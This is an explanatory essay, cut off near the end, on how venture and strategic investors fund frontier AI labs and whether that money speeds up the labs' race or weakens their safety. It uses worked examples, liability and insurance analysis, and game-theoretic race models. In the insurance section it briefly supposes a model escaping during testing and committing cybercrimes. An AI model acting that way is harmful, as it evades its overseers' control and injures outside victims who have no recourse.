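# Venture capital in frontier AI labs and its effect on safety and the race between them

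## Who pays for frontier AI and what the investors buy

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Another is Elon Musk's xAI, which has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since early 2026. Alphabet can pay for DeepMind out of its advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from technology companies, venture firms, sovereign wealth funds and, lately, the stock market.

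Critics argue that investors want large returns and so push the labs to build faster and take less care over safety. Some investors reply that speed is a good thing. Others reply that founders, the technology itself and rivalry with China would set the same pace whoever paid. The argument depends a good deal on who the investors are, and venture capitalists are only some of them.

### Why the labs need so much money

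A language model is a large collection of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers over and over until the model responds well. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Labs have found with each generation that more computing tends to produce more capable models, so each new model tends to cost more to train than the last. The lab must also pay to run the finished model for its customers, and that cost grows with every user.

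The labs now order computing by the gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it had arranged with the chipmaker Nvidia for three gigawatts of capacity to run models and two to train them. Anthropic (2026) announced agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

OpenAI's sales do not yet cover its costs, and investors make up the difference. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley history* (2026). Its loss that year was $39 billion, about three times its revenue, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

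### How a venture firm works

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families. The firm's own partners pick young private companies and buy shares in them with the fund's money. The firm traditionally charges the limited partners a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and keeps about 20% of any profit.

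A fund usually lasts about ten years. Within that time the firm needs an exit, which turns its shares into cash. The two main kinds of exit are a sale of the startup to another company and a listing on a stock exchange. After a listing, early shareholders usually have to wait out a "lockup" period before they can sell.

Companies sell shares in funding rounds, each at an agreed valuation of the whole company. A "pre-money" valuation excludes the new investment, and a "post-money" valuation includes it. In early 2026, OpenAI took in $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which made its post-money valuation $852 billion.

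Most startups return little and a few return enormous sums, so a fund's result depends on whether it owned one of the few. Good results are harder to achieve for large funds. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at PitchBook, a company that collects data on private investment, gives an example. A $10 million investment that grows fiftyfold brings in $500 million, an excellent result for a small fund. For Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley firm that figures most in this debate, it would equal about 3% of the money it had raised for new funds that year. A firm of that size needs large holdings in very large companies, and few companies are as large as the frontier labs.

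Venture funds need the companies they back to list or sell. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026), the industry's trade body, counted 859 private American companies worth at least $1 billion each. Only 30 to 40 of them reached an exit in 2025. Limited partners have waited years for cash, and a listing by OpenAI or Anthropic is one of the few events that could deliver a lot of it.

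### From donations to the stock market

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk, Sam Altman and other backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but far less arrived. Donors got no shares or claim on profits. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the computing they wanted, so they set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and committed billions more in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Venture firms also invested, including Khosla Ventures in 2019 and Thrive Capital, which led a $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it similarly came to rely on Amazon and Google.

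In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion, then the largest private round in history, while Anthropic raised $13 billion and xAI $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, in a round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue. OpenAI closed its $122 billion round on 31 March. On 28 May Anthropic announced its last private round, $65 billion at $965 billion post-money, which put its valuation above OpenAI's.

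Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *Venture Monitor*, put OpenAI's total fundraising by the end of June at $181.9 billion and Anthropic's at $124.3 billion. The three rounds of 2026 make up about 70% of the combined total, so most of the money has had only months to affect the labs' conduct.

Anthropic then filed its S-1, the disclosure document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market debut, according to The Paypers. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at around $97.17. That closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, counting only the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" count, which adds shares that employees and others have rights to receive. The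 $2 trillion figure in headlines was based on the day's peak share price.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. All of them make chips or sell cloud computing, so about a quarter of the money Anthropic raised in its listing came from the industry that supplies it. Anthropic's seven founders together kept about 10% of the company.

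OpenAI, by contrast, is staying private for now. It announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, but it had not settled on a date. Altman, its chief executive, later told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to list, citing the demands of safety and alignment. That reason may well be sincere, but OpenAI also has enough money to wait. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, while leaving room for an earlier date. She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. OpenAI has meanwhile gone back to private investors, reportedly seeking a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion.

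### How much of it is venture money

Andreessen Horowitz co-led OpenAI's March round, which makes it sound like one of the main sources of the $122 billion. It cannot have been. OpenAI had announced the three largest commitments a month earlier: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. OpenAI (2026) then reported that individuals had put in over $3 billion through their banks. If the February commitments carried over unchanged, the round breaks down like this:

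| Source | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | 41% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 25% |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | 25% |
| Individuals, through banks | over $3 billion | about 2.5% |
| Everyone else | under $9 billion | about 7% |

"Everyone else" covers 25 named investors. They include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Thrive, but also Microsoft, BlackRock, Fidelity, the University of California's investment office and the state-backed funds MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore. Conventional venture firms therefore supplied only part of that 7%.

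SoftBank is hard to classify because it runs large venture funds of its own, but OpenAI describes it as a strategic partner and the two companies work together on data centres. If SoftBank is counted as a financial investor, financial investors of every kind supplied at most just over a third of the round. Amazon and Nvidia supplied about two thirds.

The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price that the other investors accept. Here the price was public before most of the financial investors had joined. The $852 billion valuation in March is the $730 billion valuation from February plus the new money. Andreessen Horowitz may have taken part in the earlier talks, but there is no sign in either announcement that it set the terms.

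The investors also had different aims. A venture firm buys shares hoping to sell them for more. Amazon and Nvidia gained a customer as well as shares. OpenAI announced their investments on the same day as a multi-year partnership with Amazon and an order for Nvidia-based capacity. A company that invests in a lab and also sells to it, buys from it or competes with it is called a strategic investor. It can profit from the lab's growth even if its shares do poorly.

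Financial investors matter more at Anthropic. Of the $65 billion it raised in May, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, so up to $50 billion came from other investors, including three memory-chip makers. Sequoia, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks led the round. TMTPost's *Anthropic获老股东加码，红杉资本、光速创投等拟向其IPO再投数十亿美元*, a brief Chinese news item that relays other reporting, later gave totals for some investors. Iconiq had invested over $6 billion in Anthropic by November, Lightspeed over $3.5 billion, and Sequoia about $3 billion for roughly 1% of the company. These are huge investments by venture capital standards, but together they come to about a tenth of what Anthropic had raised by the middle of the year.

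All this seems to clash with the much-repeated statistic that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of venture dollars committed to US startups in the first half of 2026. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* reports the figure and credits PitchBook. There are two problems here.

Axios's percentage looks wrong. PitchBook's total for American venture deals in those six months is $412.7 billion, and the two labs raised $217 billion, or 53% of it. Their share of the $355.9 billion that went to AI companies was 61%, so Axios may have mistaken a share of AI deals for a share of all deals. The research company Crunchbase, which counts startups worldwide, put the two labs' share at 43% of $510 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026).

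The larger problem is the phrase "venture dollars". PitchBook counts every outside purchase of shares in a startup, whether the buyer is an individual, a venture firm, a corporation or a mutual fund. The total includes Amazon's $50 billion, for example, so it doesn't show how much venture firms invested. Fortune (2026) mistook the total for venture firms' spending when it wrote that American venture capitalists had "deployed" $412.7 billion. US venture funds raised only $72.4 billion from their limited partners in the same half-year. They could have spent more than that, since funds invest over several years and PitchBook leaves out those that describe themselves as growth funds, but the gap is far too wide for venture firms to have been the main source.

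Deal totals can overstate the share of the money that came from non-venture investors, as well as the share from venture firms. The NVCA credits corporations, hedge funds and other non-venture investors with 83% of the value invested in American startups in 2025, yet it puts their own money at $80 billion to $100 billion or more, out of $320 billion. Both figures can be right only if the 83% is the full value of every deal these investors joined, including what venture firms paid.

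### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, in 2009 with a fund of $300 million. By January 2026 it managed over $90 billion, according to McCormick's profile of the firm, *The Power Brokers*. McCormick is a friend and former adviser of the firm, which published the profile in its own newsletter, so his praise needs discounting, but his list of holdings is easy to check.

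That month the firm announced over $15 billion in new funds. Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Why Are We Here?* that this was more than 18% of all the venture money raised in the United States in 2025. The largest part, $6.75 billion, went to the growth fund, which invests in older and bigger companies. In August, George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that this fund had reached $8.5 billion.

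The firm has held stakes in three frontier labs:

- **OpenAI.** It bought shares in 2023 and co-led the round of March 2026.
- **xAI.** It joined the $6 billion round of May 2024. SpaceX, in which the firm was already an investor, acquired xAI in early 2026 and listed in June.
- **Safe Superintelligence (SSI).** It was among the first investors, in September 2024, in this lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

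Anthropic did not name Andreessen Horowitz among the investors in its May round. The firm's biggest bet is Databricks, a data company, rather than the labs. Databricks made up 23% of the net value of the firm's funds in McCormick's account. Andreessen Horowitz is a giant among venture firms, but OpenAI's March round alone was larger than everything the firm managed at the start of the year. If the firm has shaped what the labs do, the amount of money it supplied is unlikely to be the reason.

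### Three claims in one critique

People who blame investors for the pace of AI tend to treat three claims as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

The simplest claim is that investors make labs go faster than the labs' own leaders would choose. This is true only if some shareholder wants more speed and has a way to get it, such as a vote, a board seat or the power to refuse further funding. OpenAI wrote in February that its new funding would let it "move faster on our mission". That links the funding to speed, but it doesn't show whether anyone other than OpenAI's own management was asking to go faster.

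A more serious charge is that investors weaken safeguards. This does not follow from the claim about speed, because a lab could train models quickly and still test them thoroughly. Evidence for the charge would be a shortened evaluation, an abandoned commitment or a release against the advice of safety staff, together with some sign that shareholders influenced the decision.

The last claim is that **the supply of capital itself intensifies the race**, and that money from passive investors does so as much as money from demanding ones. Once two rivals have raised a combined $217 billion within six months, each can afford to try to outrun the other, and each knows that the other can too. Writers on AI policy call the result race dynamics, the pull on each competitor to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead.

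Venture firms' small share of the money is strong evidence that they aren't responsible for the amount of capital raised, at least at OpenAI. If every financial firm had stayed out of the March round, the company would still have raised about $113 billion. The small share is much weaker evidence against claims that venture firms affect speed and safeguards, because an investor with a small stake can have a lot of influence if its contract gives it the right powers.

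## Why a venture fund can gain from speed while others bear the risk

According to the usual argument, a venture fund that can hurry a lab has a reason to do so, because it shares the profits if a risky plan works but bears very little of the harm if the plan ends in disaster. It can therefore prefer the faster plan even if the risk to everyone else is large.

### A few companies earn most of the money

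Venture capital returns are uneven. In data from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985, about 6% of the investments had produced about 60% of the returns (Dixon, 2015, *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*).

Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also compared funds by their big winners, meaning investments that returned more than ten times their cost. These returned around twenty times their cost at good funds and almost seventy times at the best ones. The best funds also lost money more often than the good funds did. Dixon concluded that great investors, like the baseball player Babe Ruth, swing hard and miss a lot. Luck could produce much the same pattern, though, because a fund that happens to own one company that grows seventyfold will rank among the best, however badly its other investments turn out.

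AI has made venture returns even more skewed. The top 1% of sales and listings of venture-backed companies since 2023 produced roughly 80% of the total value, according to an analysis by the investment manager Commonfund, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Are Making Other AI Bets Feel Like Second Prize*. PitchBook (2026) expected the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to generate more value than all exits by American venture-backed companies since 2000. A fund that owns part of such a company can do well even if nearly all its other investments fail.

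### What the fund can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders do not owe their company's debts. If a company owes more in damages than it owns, it goes bankrupt, its shares become worthless, and its victims are not paid the rest. A venture fund holding those shares loses only what they were worth. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and a fund's accounts do not record such costs.

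The partners who run the fund risk even less, because they receive 20% of the profits but bear no share of the losses. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) compares this arrangement to a stock option, which becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens.

The law professors Broughman and Wansley use this to reverse the standard account of venture capital, in which investors monitor founders and keep reckless or lazy ones in line. They argue that the investors often want more risk than the founder does, because a founder typically has most of their wealth in one company while a fund spreads its money over many. The two sides therefore strike an unspoken bargain. The founder agrees to gamble on very fast growth, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job when the company struggles, and avoid the worst consequences if it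 fails. Employees, customers and the public bear some of the risk but have no part in the bargain.

The theory only partly fits the frontier labs. It assumes a founder who is reluctant to go fast, and the people who run OpenAI and xAI do not seem to have needed much persuading. If a founder already wants to go fast, investors can encourage that just by funding the company.

### A worked example

Suppose a fund has a $100 million stake in a lab. If the lab succeeds, the stake pays $2 billion, and if it fails, the stake pays nothing. The lab can follow a careful plan or a fast one. The fast plan is more likely to succeed but has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm to outsiders.

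To compare the plans, multiply each outcome by its probability:

| | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 30% |
| Fund's expected payoff | $400 million | $600 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | none | $2 billion |

The fast plan is worth $200 million more to the fund and costs outsiders $2 billion, ten times as much. If the fund's other investments have already repaid the limited partners, its managers can expect about $40 million of the extra profit and the limited partners about $160 million.

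Now suppose the fund had to pay for part of the harm. A tenth of the harm would cost it $200 million in expectation, which cancels the gain, so the fund would prefer the careful plan if its share were any larger. If the limited partners paid instead, they would prefer the careful plan once their share passed 8%, because they keep only four-fifths of the profit, or $160 million.

These numbers are invented, and comparing the fund's gain with everyone's loss leaves out the other shareholders, who also gain from the fast plan. If the fund owns 1% of the lab, the shareholders together gain an expected $20 billion, far more than outsiders lose. If it owns 20%, they gain only $1 billion, which is half the expected harm. The fund chooses the fast plan in both cases, so the example shows only that it would choose speed whether or not speed was bad for society.

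### What is special about venture capital

Limited liability protects Amazon and a retired teacher with an index fund just as it protects a venture firm, so the calculation above applies to any shareholder. If venture capital is worse than other kinds of ownership, the reason must be its skewed returns, the short life of a fund or the way firms raise their next fund.

Venture returns are skewed, so a fund that has written off most of its companies needs a huge success from one of the rest, and a modest, safe result hardly helps. Funds also have limited lives, so a fund may have sold its shares before an accident happens, and the loss then falls on whoever bought them. Buyers who understood the risk would pay less for the shares, but they often know less about it than the sellers do.

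The need for large returns can also lead investors to gamble on waiting. Broughman and Wansley describe a lawsuit over Good Technology, whose ordinary shareholders accused the venture capitalists on its board of refusing a stock market listing. The shareholders said the listing would have paid too little for the venture capitalists to earn their share of the profits. The company held out for a better deal, which never came.

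Venture firms can also profit from a high valuation before they sell any shares. Dina (2026) reports in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* that Menlo Ventures raised $3 billion in June, the most in its 50-year history, on the basis of an Anthropic stake worth about $14 billion on paper. The traditional 2% annual fee on a $3 billion fund is $60 million a year, whatever the Anthropic shares eventually sell for.

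One famous success can help a venture firm for years. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* used data on individual venture investments and found that each additional stock market listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of later listings up to 8% higher. Firms with early successes seem to have done better because success got them into more attractive deals, as they did not keep choosing the right industries and times to invest. A venture firm therefore has a reason beyond the profit on its shares to want a frontier lab's valuation to rise quickly.

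The need to raise another fund can also make investors cautious. *Venture Capital and Career Concerns* (Crain, 2013) models fund managers who fear that a bad result will end their careers, and finds that they may choose investments that are too safe. Good early results reduce this fear, and the managers then take more risk. Crain tested the idea on cash flows from 181 venture funds. If he is right, the firms most free to take risks are those that already hold a very successful investment, such as Menlo.

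But those firms also have more to lose. Spark Capital was on course for about twelve times the $777 million it had put into Anthropic, according to Private Equity International's *Spark Capital poised to see about 12x return on $777m Anthropic bet*. That makes the stake worth roughly $9 billion, and a disaster at Anthropic would now cost Spark that amount rather than just the $777 million it invested. Investors who bought at a valuation of $965 billion in May have a different reason for caution, since they cannot hope for a fiftyfold return. The gambling argument fits early investors in a small lab much better than the people who supplied most of the money in 2026.

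### What studies of venture-backed companies have found

Some evidence links venture capital to bringing products to market faster. *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy* (Hellmann and Puri, 2000) compared high-technology startups in Silicon Valley with and without venture capital, using hand-collected data. The venture-backed companies took significantly less time to bring a product to market, and the difference was largest among innovators, as opposed to companies that imitated existing products. Venture capitalists may have picked startups that were going to be quick anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speed they caused.

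*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gathers 614 cases in which someone accused a venture-backed American startup of fraud. Private companies can hide fraud for a long time, so comparing known cases would mislead. The paper therefore compares companies that had just listed on the stock market, where lawyers and regulators examine all of them closely. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely than others to face a shareholder class action within two years of listing, after adjustments for industry, year, size and earlier growth. That is a large gap, given an average rate of about 8%.

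The rest of the study provides evidence against the idea that pushy investors corrupt startups. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where venture capitalists controlled it or shared control. Each additional investor raised the likelihood by 8.4% relative to the average, perhaps because people supervise less when they expect others to do it. Startups that raised their first money in a hot market, when investors were chasing deals, also had more fraud later. In a revised version, Dyck and colleagues enlarged the sample to 654 startups, and these main results held.

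Venture capitalists have been supervising startups less. Broughman and Wansley cite research showing that venture capitalists controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the first large funding round in 2002, but 10.1% in 2017. Venture capitalists also replace founders less often. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders who ran their companies lost the job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder within four years. Andreessen Horowitz has made a point of protecting founders who run their own companies.

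So investors may create more danger by providing large sums without oversight than by giving orders. Fraud is an imperfect proxy for unsafe AI, and the typical startup in the study had raised $47 million, which a frontier lab can spend in days. Some of the accusations were probably false, since the sample includes lawsuits that judges dismissed. But fraud usually costs investors money, which gives them a reason to stop it. If they often fail to do so, they are unlikely to do better at preventing harm to other people.

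### Do investors pay for accidents anyway?

A serious accident would ruin the lab's valuation, which gives investors a reason to be careful, as defenders of venture capital can point out, but that reason may be too weak. In the worked example, the most the fund can lose in an accident is its $2 billion stake. A 2% chance of that loss costs the fund $40 million in expectation, and the fast plan is still $160 million better for the fund.

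The answer is stronger if an accident at one lab would hurt the whole industry, because the venture firm would then lose money on its other holdings too. Those holdings would have to fall by $8 billion to cancel the remaining $160 million. For a firm the size of Andreessen Horowitz, with its $90 billion, that is a drop of about 9%, which a catastrophe could easily cause. A small fund with one good AI investment has no such reason to hold back. A large firm wouldn't either if its stake in the lab were ten times as big, because its other losses would then have to reach $80 billion.

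Customers also impose some discipline on labs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If a lab's coding agent wrecks a client's systems, the client can leave and warn others. But if a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, the victims may not be customers, so they may have no business to take elsewhere. Even paying customers can reward safety only if they can judge it. Market pressure is therefore more likely to make products reliable than to make labs careful during training and testing.

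One reply is that a venture fund's limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, would share the losses from an accident that damaged the whole economy. Broughman and Wansley treat these investors' small stakes in a great many companies as a reason for them to welcome risk, since one failed startup hardly affects them. But diversification offers little protection against an accident that lowers the value of most of their holdings at once.

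Even a small share of the harm can make caution the better choice for a venture fund's limited partners. A pension fund that supplied 5% of the venture fund's money would receive $8 million of the extra $160 million. If its other investments absorbed just 0.4% of the $2 billion in expected harm, they would lose $8 million, cancelling the gain. A very large pension fund might plausibly be that exposed. Other limited partners backed venture firms that own no part of a frontier lab, so they would share the losses but not the gains.

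This reply has two gaps. Much of the harm might be death, illness or lost freedom, which would reduce the value of a portfolio only indirectly. Limited partners also leave the choice of companies to the managers, whose 20% share of the profit does not shrink when a pension fund's other shares fall. In the example, the managers still expect $40 million from a plan that leaves their clients worse off.

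A venture firm's limited partners could refuse to invest in its next fund, but the big firms are currently in a strong position. Funds of over $1 billion took almost 72% of the money that American venture firms raised in the first part of 2026, according to Fortune's *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture* (2026). Limited partners are paying for access to a handful of winners, as Axios described the pitch, and are unlikely to give it up just because a manager favours speed.

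### Liability and compulsory insurance

The obvious remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it causes. Its shareholders would then bear the cost through a lower share value, so they would want the careful plan whenever the expected damages exceeded the expected gain. But a company can pay only what it has. Lawyers call a company that cannot cover the damages it owes "judgment-proof".

Suppose the fund owns a fifth of the lab, so that the lab is worth $10 billion if it succeeds. Suppose also that the accident strikes after the success, when the lab has the most to lose. The fund's choice then depends on how much of the $100 billion in damages the victims can actually collect:

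| Damages the victims can collect | Expected cost to the fund | Fund's gain from the fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200 million |
| $10 billion, all the lab is worth | $40 million | $160 million |
| $30 billion, with $20 billion of insurance | $120 million | $80 million |
| $50 billion | $200 million | $0 |
| $100 billion, the full harm | $400 million | a loss of $200 million |

If the lab had to pay for all the harm it caused, the fund would prefer that it move more slowly. But the lab can pay at most $10 billion, so the fund still prefers speed.

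Insurance can close part of the gap. The insurer collects a premium every year, before anything goes wrong, and can charge more for the fast plan. It can also inspect the lab and refuse cover based on what it finds. The law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company that could never pay the full damages has little reason to insure against them. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies took less care when bankruptcy limited what they would have to pay, and that compulsory insurance could help. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

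Insurance also gives the insured company less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell a careful lab from a reckless one, it will charge both the same, and compulsory insurance could make things worse. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes and encourage the few big labs to form a specialised insurer that they own together, so that each would have a financial interest in the others' precautions. He would stop a lab from using only an insurer of its own, since the lab would still bear the risk.

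The size of the possible losses is a harder problem, because Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Even with that much cover, the fast plan in the table is still $80 million ahead. Existing policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people fear from advanced AI.

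The largest labs can now pay far more in damages. When Trout wrote, investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion. Its listing alone has since raised over $80 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would hurt the company without necessarily bankrupting it. Liability should therefore influence Anthropic's shareholders more than the backers of a small new lab. But much of a lab's market value depends on expected future profits, and it could disappear in the same week as an accident. No lab could pay damages in the trillions.

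Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort for harm on that scale and charge the labs premiums that reflect the risk. No insurer could compensate the victims of an existential disaster, so the premium would in effect be a tax on danger. It could still change the fund's choice, because the lab would pay it in advance. A charge equal to the full $2 billion of expected harm would cost the fund $400 million and make the careful plan the better one. But someone would first have to estimate the danger. If officials put the chance of an accident at 0.5% when it was really 2%, the fund's share of the charge would be only $100 million, and the fund would choose the fast plan again.

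## How extra money changes a race between labs

The example of the careful plan and the fast plan had only one lab. A lab with rivals may choose the fast plan even if its owners would prefer the careful one, because a competitor could otherwise finish first. Several mathematical models describe this kind of race. None includes an investor who wants a return, but each includes something that investment can change: the number of labs, their computing power, the reward for winning or the effort put into safety.

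### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so lowering its safety raises its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

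Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, a firm does not care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster just because coming first isn't worth very much, so low enmity doesn't have to mean that the firms are friendly.

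Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know it, and e is 1. B can score at most 0.5, by taking no precautions. A can therefore choose a safety level of about 0.3 and still win. The chance of disaster is then 70%, even though the more capable team wins and neither team wants a disaster.

Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 40%, because A can raise its safety to 0.6. Doing so lowers A's score to 0.2. B could match that score by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but winning that way is worth only 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so B has no reason to try.

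There is no money in this model, but money can buy capability. Go back to an enmity of 1 and suppose that investors add 0.2 to one team's capability. If they back B, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If they back A, its lead grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. If they back both equally, nothing changes. **What matters here is who gets the money, because a close second forces the leader to cut corners.**

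Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
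| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they then have less reason to take risks.

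### When rivals can hold back together

The teams in that model choose once and cannot make deals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when companies would keep up their precautions on the understanding that others would too. They named five things that make this more likely: trust, a large gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everybody cheats.

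Suppose two careful labs earn 10 each and two careless labs earn 4 each, but if only one is careful, it earns nothing and the careless one earns 8. A lab should then be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If a careless lab could earn 9 against a careful rival, the lab would need to be more than 80% sure, and at 10 or more, it would never earn more by being careful, however sure it was. Doubling all the payoffs leaves the two-thirds threshold unchanged. Investment therefore makes cooperation harder if it raises the payoff from beating a careful rival relative to the payoff from succeeding alongside one, but not if it only makes the whole industry more valuable.

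Askell and her colleagues thought companies would find it easier to cooperate when they interact repeatedly, because they can reward and punish each other. They conceded that being first might not be worth much in AI, since followers can copy the leader's research.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

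Let h be the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever exactly as profitable as it is under the model's actual risk. Two strategies can then be stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by departing from one alone. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves to match safety research:

- **h below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not.
- **h between that and (1 − g)α.** Both are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
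- **h above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not.

So selfish firms can restrain themselves, but only if they are frightened enough of a disaster that would hurt them. In one example of the middle case, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, which puts h between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better by pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too, so it races.

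Once firms are far ahead of safety research, even those following the pacing strategy keep racing, because waiting for the research to catch up is no longer worthwhile. A sudden rush of capital could plausibly push two labs past that point before they have agreed on anything.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will stop first.

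*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reverses Armstrong's finding about information. In its model, a firm that can hide its progress for a while builds a lead before its rival notices, so secrecy makes pacing harder unless the danger is very high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that Emery-Xu and two co-authors also found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. For labs that watch each other over several years, Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic than a single blind choice.

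### A bigger prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) used a model to separate the incentive to win a prize from other reasons to hurry. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up as a company worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π. Finishing the takeoff early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

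A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and shows that it equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In his main scenario the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, and it has three parts:

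- **Discounting, 0.25%.** Money that arrives later is worth less.
- **Shared hazard, 0.5%.** Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A delay must therefore remove three times as much danger before a lab thinks it worthwhile.
- **The contest, 7.5%.** A head start takes some of the rivals' chances of winning.

A common rule that bound all three labs would remove the second and third parts, leaving a hurdle of 0.25%. Changing the prize or the number of labs gives the following results:

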